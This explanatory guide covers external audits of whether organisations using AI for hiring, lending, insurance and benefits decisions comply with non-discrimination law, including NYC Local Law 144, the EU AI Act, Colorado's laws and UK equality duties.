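# External audits of whether AI deployers comply with non-discrimination law

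## What an external discrimination audit of an AI deployer is

In an external discrimination audit, someone outside an organisation examines whether its use of an AI system breaks non-discrimination law. Employers use AI systems to sort job applications, banks to decide who can borrow and at what rate, and public bodies to decide who is eligible for a pension or housing help. The auditor studies how the organisation makes such decisions and reports whether it meets criteria set in advance.

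Suppose an employer buys a screening tool that scores each job application from 0 to 100. The employer sets the cut-off at 80 and rejects everyone below it. Two recruiters read the remaining applications and choose whom to interview. After a year, a regulator asks the employer to show that its screening does not discriminate. The employer forwards a report from the software company, whose own testers found no bias in the scores.

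The employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions about people. The software company is the *provider*, the organisation that builds or sells the system (American laws often say "developer" or "vendor"). The provider's report covers the scores, but it is not enough to answer the regulator's question, because the answer also depends on the employer's cut-off, applicants and recruiters.

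The cut-off score can change an audit's result even when the software and the applicants' scores stay the same. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. With a cut-off of 50, 800 men and 710 women pass, so the women's pass rate is 89 percent of the men's. With a cut-off of 80, 100 men and 57 women pass, and the figure drops to 57 percent. These numbers are made up, but a small gap in average scores commonly becomes a much larger relative gap in pass rates when the cut-off is high.

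The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) showed that Amazon's face-recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have used the 99 percent confidence threshold it recommends for public safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used the product's default setting of 80 percent, and that real users probably did the same. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) cites the dispute as a reason to audit systems as people actually use them.

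Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that a tool trained on one company's data may show bias at another company that attracts different applicants. They also argue that bias can come from how components are combined. For example, a program that extracts facts from résumés may look fine alone and still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. The provider rarely sees how its product performs at each customer, and the customer usually cannot inspect the algorithm, so testing only the provider or only the customer can miss bias.

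Recruiters may simply follow the score, a habit known as automation bias. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) connects this habit with lack of time and the wish to avoid responsibility. Or recruiters may apply their own preferences to the shortlist. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 field studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of the studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, but the review found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview, which is a good reason for an audit to look beyond the software's output.

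Deployers also remain legally responsible when they buy a tool from someone else. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that US federal guidance had warned employers that they remain liable for discrimination caused by the algorithmic tools they use. Providers can also face claims. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), a rejected applicant sued Workday, whose platform collects and screens applications on its customers' websites. Workday argued that the anti-discrimination statutes don't cover software vendors, and the court replied that this would let companies escape liability by handing hiring over to someone else, or to AI. The court has let the claims go forward on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to Business Law Today's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*. In May 2025, it conditionally certified a nationwide collective action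 for applicants over forty.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

A *protected characteristic* is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. The list is finite and varies by country and statute. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that an AI system may sort people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected characteristic. Most non-discrimination statutes do not cover such sorting, even if it seems unfair.

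*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. American lawyers call it disparate treatment. The employer in the example would discriminate directly if it configured the tool to deduct ten points from the score of every applicant over 55.

*Indirect discrimination*, called disparate impact in the United States, means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that trains a system to find "good" employees, defined as those who are rarely late. Poorer people may live further out and depend on worse transport. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the rule puts them at a disadvantage, even if they do the job better than their colleagues in other respects.

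Arshon Harper makes a similar allegation against a deployer in an American case. He applied for about 150 jobs at the broadcaster Sirius XM, which screened applications with a tool from iCIMS, and says the company rejected him for all but one. According to the National Law Review, Harper alleges that the tool relied on schools, employment history and zip codes, and that these worked as proxies for race. Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) reported that the case was still open in August 2026.

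A difference between groups does not by itself prove indirect discrimination, because the definition includes the words "without adequate justification". Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device under the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

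An auditor may have to investigate whether discrimination is direct or indirect. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort its applications and trained it on admission decisions from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the earlier selectors apparently had. In a case like this, an auditor has to find out which inputs lowered these applicants' scores. A program that marks applicants down for being women discriminates directly. If it marks them down for a career break, which more women than men may have on their forms, the auditor has to ask whether this is indirect discrimination and whether the deployer can justify the rule.

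### What separates an audit from its neighbours

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with predefined standards. Under this definition, an audit differs from other evaluations mainly because its criteria are set before the evidence is gathered and someone independent makes the judgement.

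An organisation usually carries out an *impact assessment* on itself, without an independent judge. The assessment covers possible consequences and trade-offs as well as measured performance, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as broader and less strictly defined than most audits. Canada's version for federal institutions is a questionnaire, which had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation when Cen and Alur surveyed it for *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Such an assessment is useful to an auditor, but it is still the deployer's own account of itself.

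A *certification* is a formal statement that a product or process meets a standard, and it may be based on an audit. For example, under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, need a conformity assessment before they go on the market. The provider carries out the assessment or, in some cases, a notified body does (an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose). The assessment takes place before the employer in the example has chosen its cut-off, so the certificate cannot cover the cut-off.

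A *research study* is done to learn something, perhaps about a labour market or a method, and need not end in a verdict on anyone's compliance. Writers disagree about which studies count as audits. Vecchione and colleagues observe that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, whereas social scientists keep the word for a particular kind of field experiment. Raji and colleagues say that convention withholds the word from the work of journalists, academics and non-profits, even though such work exposed some of the worst failures. Verma and colleagues apply it to journalism. It seems more useful to decide by what the examiner did. A newspaper that states a legal standard, gathers evidence on one deployer and judges the deployer by that standard has done an auditor's work.

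### Who audits, and when

In an *internal audit*, the deployer's own staff do the work. An *external auditor* is part of neither the deployer nor the provider, regardless of who pays. An audit is *commissioned* if the audited party orders and pays for it, and *uncommissioned* if a regulator, newspaper or research group does it without being hired by the audited party. Published sources do not use these terms consistently.

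| Who does the work | Cen and Alur | Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own staff | Internal auditor | First-party audit, internal oversight |
| A firm that the deployer hires to audit it | External auditor | Often "third-party audit", but still internal oversight because of the contract |
| A regulator or other outsider that the deployer did not hire | Third-party auditor | External oversight |

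Cen and Alur call hired auditors "external" and those not hired "third-party", while Raji and colleagues would not call a hired firm "external".

Internal auditors can see a great deal, but Verma and colleagues report that organisations rarely publish the findings and that outsiders tend not to believe them. A commissioned auditor can get similar access by contract, at some risk to its independence. Uncommissioned auditors have no obligations to the deployer, but it may give them no access. Some never tell the organisation that they are testing it, so they see only what any applicant could see.

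Audits also differ in timing. Cen and Alur call an audit *retrospective* when it evaluates past behaviour and *prospective* when it takes place before use or tests situations that have not yet arisen. For the employer in the example, a retrospective audit would follow each of last year's 2,000 applications through the score, the cut-off and the recruiters' choice. It would examine real decisions about real applicants, but only after the employer had rejected people. A prospective test would run old or invented applications through the tool before launch. It can catch a fault before it harms anyone, and it can include rare cases, such as an applicant with an unusual disability. But the tester has to guess who will apply, and must either leave out the recruiters or ask them to judge applications they know are tests.

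A test done before a system is used also becomes outdated. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that providers update and retrain their software and that cut-offs change, while regulations tend to assume a fixed system that someone can check once a year.

### Where the practice came from

The earliest precursor of these audits is the field experiment. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups relied mainly on information and persuasion. Once civil rights laws existed, field experiments became a way to enforce them. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large tests in which real people looked for homes, and the tests showed widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers.

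Later researchers sent written applications instead of using actors. In one well-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending each employer four résumés that varied systematically. They found that Black applicants got markedly fewer callbacks, all else equal. Such tests deceive the employer, but courts have accepted the classic versions as lawful, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023). *Auditing of AI* (2024) describes the method as suitable for AI systems too.

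These audits also have roots in employment law. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures gave American employers a numerical warning sign called the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate falls below 80 percent of the highest group's rate, the employer should be ready to show that its procedure is job-related. The employer in the example meets this threshold with a cut-off of 50 but not with a cut-off of 80.

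The EEOC has been moving to rescind its part of these guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's 2026 agenda projected final action in November, effective January 2027, and did not change other agencies' use of the guidelines. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a law firm commentary, interprets the move as aimed at the disparate impact theory. However, withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the disparate impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act, because an agency cannot repeal a statute.

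Outsiders began to test commercial AI systems in the 2010s. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Gender Shades, a test associated with the Algorithmic Justice League, examined commercial face-analysis software and influenced official testing. Raji and colleagues write that the US standards institute NIST had not measured demographic differences in its regular tests of face-recognition products before Gender Shades. When NIST did measure them, it found that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

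New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect from July 2023, was the first law in the United States to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. It put the obligation on employers.

### The order of the work

For the employer in the example, an external audit would run roughly as follows.

1. The parties work out which laws apply to this decision, in this place, for these applicants.
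2. They turn those duties into criteria, each specific enough for an auditor to find it met or not met. One of them concerns permissibility: whether the employer may use this tool, with these inputs, for this decision at all.
3. The employer or a regulator chooses an auditor who is competent and has no stake in the answer. An uncommissioned auditor chooses itself.
4. The auditor collects the evidence: applications, scores, past cut-offs, the recruiters' decisions, data on protected characteristics, and some way of running the tool.
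5. The auditor measures how outcomes differ between groups at each stage, from the score to the job offer.
6. To find out why they differ, the auditor submits test applications to the tool and studies how the recruiters use its scores.
7. Where a group does worse, the auditor examines whether the employer can justify the rule responsible, and whether another workable rule would do the same job with a smaller difference.
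8. The auditor reports the findings, the employer corrects what failed, and someone checks the correction.

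## Finding out which legal duties apply

An auditor has to know the law before deciding what to measure. If the employer in the example hires in New York City, a local law requires someone independent to carry out a prescribed calculation every year. If it hires in Berlin, the EU's AI Act does not require an outside audit, and the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring do not start until December 2027. In both cities, the employer can still lose a discrimination case even if it complies with these rules.

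It helps to sort laws by what they require of the deployer. A few require an external audit, and more require the deployer to assess its own system, inform people or keep records. General discrimination law requires no audit, but it forbids discrimination, so a deployer that has to defend its decisions needs evidence about them. Many deployers have duties under several laws, and complying with one is seldom a defence under another.

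### New York City's audit requirement

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) is the clearest example of a law that requires an outside audit. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

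The law covers jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to such an office. It applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer in the example rejects everyone who scores below 80 without considering anything else, so the law would cover its tool. If recruiters read every application and gave the score less weight than work experience, the law would not apply, even if the score influenced their decisions. An auditor should therefore observe how recruiters work before accepting that a tool is exempt.

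The auditor must calculate each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who move forward, and its *impact ratio*, which is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The rules require these figures for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but not for age or disability. An audit under this law would not have tested for the age discrimination alleged in *Mobley v. Workday*, where the certified group consists of applicants over forty.

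For tools that produce scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a problem at a higher cut-off. In the example, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's was much lower at a cut-off of 80 than at 50. The median lies between the two, so the auditor's calculation would not show the lower ratio at 80.

The figures may also describe other companies' applicants. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. When there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data and explain where it came from.

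New York City's Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. In one of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, though the example includes only 12 of them. This ratio is far below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb. According to the city's guidance, Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on an audit's results, but federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. An employer can therefore comply fully with the audit law by publishing a ratio that a rejected applicant later cites in court.

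The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000, plus penalties for missing notices. The city began enforcement on 5 July 2023, though state auditors later found that it enforced the law poorly.

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, in effect from October 2027, draws on this law but requires written notices instead of an audit, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

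### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI in its Annex III. They include hiring, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Organisations that use such systems have a set of duties under *Article 26*, as the European Commission publishes it. The ones that matter most to a discrimination auditor are these:

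- Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
- They must monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.
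- They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them.
- Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a system at the workplace. Deployers must also inform people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

None of these duties requires a deployer to compare outcomes between groups, so an auditor could find that a deployer met all of them and still not know whether women or older applicants do worse. The minimum period for keeping logs is also short. If the employer in the example kept its logs for only six months, an auditor who arrived after a year would find the first six months of logs gone. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the logs with the records those rules require.

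Some deployers must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers in two further categories. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment* identifies these as credit scoring and the assessment of risk and prices in life and health insurance. The duty therefore covers a bank that scores loan applicants but not an ordinary private employer, even though hiring is on the high-risk list.

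The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, and who is likely to be affected. It must also identify specific risks of harm to those groups, describe the human oversight, and explain what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that supervises AI products. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. The provider may not know the deployer's cut-off or its applicants, so an auditor should be wary of the provider's version. A later wording of *Article 27* also lets deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment, so part of the assessment may be in that document.

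The Act does not require anyone outside the organisation to verify this assessment. Providers of systems for hiring, credit, insurance and benefits also check for themselves that their systems conform to the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, only biometric systems among the Annex III uses may need a check by an outside body. The Commission can extend outside checks to the other areas, but for now a declaration of conformity for a hiring tool records the provider's own judgement.

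Deployers must cooperate with the authorities that enforce the EU AI Act. *Equality bodies*, the national institutions that promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination, can obtain documents that the Act requires. They could previously request these directly from companies, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they now request them from the market surveillance authority. The authority must provide access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the documents from the provider or deployer. The European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* describes this change as a reduction in equality bodies' powers, and it does make them depend on another agency's speed. If the documents don't settle whether there was discrimination, an equality body can still ask the authority to organise technical testing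 of the system.

The same regulation postponed the duties in Articles 26 and 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Union said this was because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory systems. Systems already on the market or in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For example, a bank could introduce a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and avoid these duties until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

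The amendments also gave deployers a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they did not require anyone to check for bias.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Breaching Article 27 does not carry this fine, so the penalty for skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment depends on each member state's rules.

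### Colorado's 2024 law and its replacement

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have given auditors much more to examine. It required deployers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess their systems' impact every year. Legislators postponed the law, then voted in May 2026 to replace it. The replacement passed the House by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

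The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exemptions for some sectors. It applies when a system's output plays more than a trivial part in a decision and affects the outcome. Deployers have the following duties:

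1. Before using such a system, they must give people clear notice of it. A prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough.
2. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, they must explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the system played. They must also tell the person how to get more information and what rights they have.
3. On request, they must explain how the person can see and correct inaccurate personal data. This right does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores.
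4. On request, they must offer a human review of the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output.
5. They must keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years after each decision.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a deployer 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the deployer violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. A violation is a deceptive trade practice, for which Colorado's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

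Individuals cannot sue under the new law, but they keep their rights under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law. Courts hearing such claims must divide fault between the deployer and the provider. The new law also voids contract terms that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other. An exception protects providers when a deployer uses a tool in a way the provider did not intend. An auditor who finds an employer relying on a void term should point this out.

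In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects that the legislature removed the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also criticises the exemptions for many industries. For an auditor, the loss of the impact assessments probably matters most. A rejected applicant will now learn that a system scored her and may get a human to review the decision, but an explanation of her own case cannot show whether the system rejects women more often than men.

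In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in court, arguing that parts of it violated the US Constitution's guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case. EPIC noted in May that the new law drops many of the disputed provisions, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the state's law on automated decision-making takes effect. The Colorado Department of Law published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The department had said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The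 Chamber replied that such a statement would not bind the attorney general, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

One of the Chamber's objections concerns who must show that a system influenced a decision. Under the draft, the department would presume influence if the output was about the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision agreed with it. Suppose a recruiter sees a low score, reads the application and rejects it. Crenshaw argues that the recruiter might have rejected the application without the score, and that the draft confuses correlation with causation. That is a fair point about any single decision, but the employer can record how its recruiters decide, while an applicant has almost no way to find out. The draft would let the employer rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the recruiter independently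 reviewed substantial information. If this version is adopted, employers will have a reason to keep the records an auditor needs.

The draft would also require deployers to name the sources of the personal data they used and to give people their scores on request. The Chamber wants deployers to disclose only categories of sources and categories of scores, arguing that tracing every source is unworkable and that disclosed scores could reveal how a model works.

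### Colorado's separate rules for insurers

Since 2021, Colorado law has prohibited insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and certain other characteristics. Senate Bill 26-189 treats insurers subject to that law as already compliant in their insurance business, but the bill still applies to them as employers. An auditor may therefore have to use different criteria for an insurer's pricing model and its hiring tool.

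The details are in a regulation from the state's Division of Insurance. It has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the division extended it to private car insurance and health benefit plans in October 2025. Insurers must have a governance and risk management framework, document any testing they do for unfair discrimination, and report to the division. The regulation does not require a particular statistical test.

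In 2023 the division also published a draft rule that prescribes a test. Life insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices between groups. The draft is not binding, so an auditor has to confirm whether a final testing rule covers the insurer's line of business.

### Discrimination law in the United States

These audit and documentation duties add to general discrimination law, which applies whether or not a computer was involved in the decision. The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the part of that law that covers disparate impact, the American form of indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The EEOC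 gave its staff until the end of that September to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, which include many public bodies. The EEOC's plan to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines is part of the same policy.

Applicants can still sue under the statute, even if the EEOC closes their complaint. In a disparate impact case against an employer, a court can award back pay and order the employer to change its practice. It can award punitive damages and damages for emotional harm only for intentional discrimination. An employer that stopped testing its tools because the EEOC had stopped enforcing disparate impact law would still risk private lawsuits, and a later administration may resume enforcement.

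Several states have moved in the opposite direction. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation reports that the amendment prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions. The state has not settled how they must do so, because it postponed its rulemaking in June 2026. The amendment is enforceable through the state's ordinary procedure for discrimination complaints.

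California's employment rules on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to these systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. They do not require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider evidence of testing, or the lack of it, when it decides a claim. Connecticut's new law also lets courts consider such evidence, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. This gives employers a reason to commission an audit, provided it can withstand questions from the other side. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will also require many businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions, and in many cases to let people opt out.

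### Discrimination law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, but the characteristics it protects depend on the type of decision. In employment, they are sex, race and ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In the supply of goods and services, including loans, the EU directives cover only sex and race or ethnic origin. Many member states protect more characteristics, so an auditor who examines a bank's treatment of older or disabled borrowers has to start with national law. National law also sets the penalties, which the directives require to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

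An EU bank also has newer duties to individual borrowers under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for an explanation and a human review. These duties apply a year before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by employers, service providers and public bodies. Public bodies also have a *public sector equality duty* to give due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality whenever they exercise their functions. The Act doesn't mention AI or audits, but in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached the equality duty by using live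 face recognition without trying to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police from their own duty.

The force lost because it had not made reasonable enquiries, either itself or through independent verification, into whether the software was biased. The judges made no finding that it was biased. A British public body that uses AI to decide benefit claims could lose for the same reason even if its system treats every group alike. People affected can ask a court to declare the use unlawful, and anyone who has suffered discrimination can claim compensation. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the national regulator, can also assess whether a public body has met the duty and order it to comply.

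### The duties of four deployers

The table shows how these laws apply to four deployers in December 2026.

| Deployer | Outside audit | Own assessment, notices and records | Discrimination law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer in New York City that screens applicants with a tool | Required every year under Local Law 144 | Publish the audit summary; notify candidates who live in the city | Federal, state and city law; federal agencies give disparate impact low priority, but applicants can sue |
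| EU bank that scores loan applicants | Not required by the AI Act | Explanation and human review under consumer credit law now; the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including a fundamental rights impact assessment, from 2 December 2027, with an exemption for older systems | EU law on sex and race or ethnic origin; national law may add age, disability and others |
| Colorado life insurer that prices policies with a model | Not required | Risk management framework, records of testing and reports to the Division of Insurance now; Senate Bill 26-189 for its own hiring from 1 January 2027 | State ban on unfair discrimination through outside data and algorithms; employment law for its hiring |
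| British public body that decides benefit claims | Not required, though independent verification can help show that it met the equality duty | Evidence that it considered equality before and during use; a data protection impact assessment if the risk is high | Equality Act 2010, including the public sector equality duty |

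## Turning permissibility and public trust into checkable criteria

Discrimination laws rarely specify what an auditor should check. A British public body must have "due regard" to equality, and a deployer under the EU's AI Act must make sure its input data is "sufficiently representative". Two honest auditors could read the same records and disagree about whether a deployer had met either requirement.

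Organisations' own promises are usually vaguer. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that more than 75 organisations had published ethical guidelines. They argue that such principles tend to be read either too rigidly or so loosely that they give no practical guidance. Loose principles also allow what they call "ethics bluewashing", making unsupported claims to look more ethical. Their article is about ethics beyond what the law requires, but a loosely worded legal duty causes the same difficulty.

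### From a principle to a criterion

Suppose the employer in the example promises that its hiring is fair to women and men. An auditor could turn part of that promise into a criterion that the evidence can show to be met or not met, as follows.

1. **Principle.** Hiring is fair to women and men.
2. **Claim.** Nobody sets or changes the cut-off score without first checking how it would affect the pass rates of women and men.
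3. **Control.** This is whatever should make the claim true. Here, the software keeps the cut-off locked until the head of recruitment approves a comparison of pass rates.
4. **Evidence.** The employer supplies the software's log of settings, the comparisons and the approvals.
5. **Test.** The auditor lists every cut-off in the log, matches each one to a comparison and an approval, and recalculates some of the figures.
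6. **Rule.** The criterion is met if every cut-off has an earlier comparison and approval and the recalculated figures agree. A single cut-off without them means that it is not met.

The auditor should write the rule before seeing the evidence. Otherwise it is tempting to accept eight approvals out of nine as good enough.

This criterion covers only how the employer sets its cut-off. The employer could compare the pass rates, see that women pass at 57 percent of the men's rate, and approve the cut-off anyway. So the auditor also needs a criterion about results. It might require either that the lower pass rate is at least 80 percent of the higher one at the cut-off in use, or that the employer has evidence the job requires that cut-off. At a cut-off of 80, the employer would need to produce this evidence. Whether it would satisfy a court is a separate legal question.

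### Criterion audits and New York City's law

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a whole audit built from such statements, called a *criterion audit*, in which an independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another standard. The system must satisfy every criterion, so a good result on one cannot make up for failing another. The criteria must be public, and each must allow the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from available evidence.

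Everyone who wrote the paper works for BABL AI, which has used this framework for audits under New York City's Local Law 144 since 2022. They therefore know how such audits work in practice, but also have a commercial interest in them, which they acknowledge.

For the New York law, they wrote 14 criteria in three groups:

- **Disparate impact analysis (eight criteria).** The company must define the tool, the data, the demographic groups and what counts as a favourable outcome. It must then disclose the impact ratios and, where it uses selection rates, test whether the differences are statistically significant.
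- **Governance (three criteria).** Someone must be accountable for the risk of disparate impact, with clearly defined duties, and must have carried them out before the audit began.
- **Risk assessment (three criteria).** The company must have assessed the tool, identified the relevant risks of bias and evaluated them properly.

The law explicitly requires only a disparate impact analysis. Lam and colleagues added the other two groups because they think an auditor cannot rely on the figures without knowing how the company produced them. They give the example of a tool that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact those on the first. If the risk assessment reveals this, the auditor who checks the impact ratios should ask whether they account for page position.

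The more detailed requirements under each criterion are often the most useful. The company must justify any cut-off the tool uses, list the settings that users can change, and disclose which settings it used in the analysis. An auditor can then spot a mismatch, such as an analysis that used a cut-off of 50 when the employer uses 80. If a group's impact ratio is below 0.8, the company must justify the group's disadvantage, whereas the city's law requires only that the employer publish the ratio.

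The audit starts with a questionnaire or interviews about how the system works. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion and asks for anything missing. The auditor then verifies the evidence, for example by reading official communications or watching staff repeat a calculation. The published report gives the result for each criterion and for the audit as a whole.

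Under this procedure the company calculates its own impact ratios and the auditor verifies them, although the city's rules make the calculation part of the audit. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be unable to judge them impartially, but concede that direct testing may better prevent rubber-stamping. A company that chooses the data can pick data that makes its results look better, so it seems wise for the auditor to rerun at least some calculations from the original records.

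The criteria are also less clear-cut than the definition suggests. Several depend on whether a justification is "appropriate", which leaves much to the auditor's judgement. For example, an employer might explain a low ratio by saying that fewer women held a certain certificate. That would explain the gap without showing that the job requires the certificate.

### Permissibility comes before the statistics

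Before comparing groups, the auditor should check *permissibility*, or whether the deployer may use the system in this way, because equal results cannot make a forbidden practice lawful. The AI Act, for example, bans most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work. An employer that used such a tool to choose whom to promote would break the law even if it promoted women and men at equal rates.

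The auditor can treat permissibility as a gate with five questions.

To check whether a law bans the practice, the auditor compares any relevant ban with what staff do, since a product brochure may describe a less problematic use.

**Does the deployer have a legal basis and a legitimate aim?** Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, examines government systems using questions in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, including whether the agency has documented its legal basis for processing personal data and whether it uses the data in line with the original purpose. An auditor can check that the document exists, predates the system's launch and cites a law that covers the decision the system is used for.

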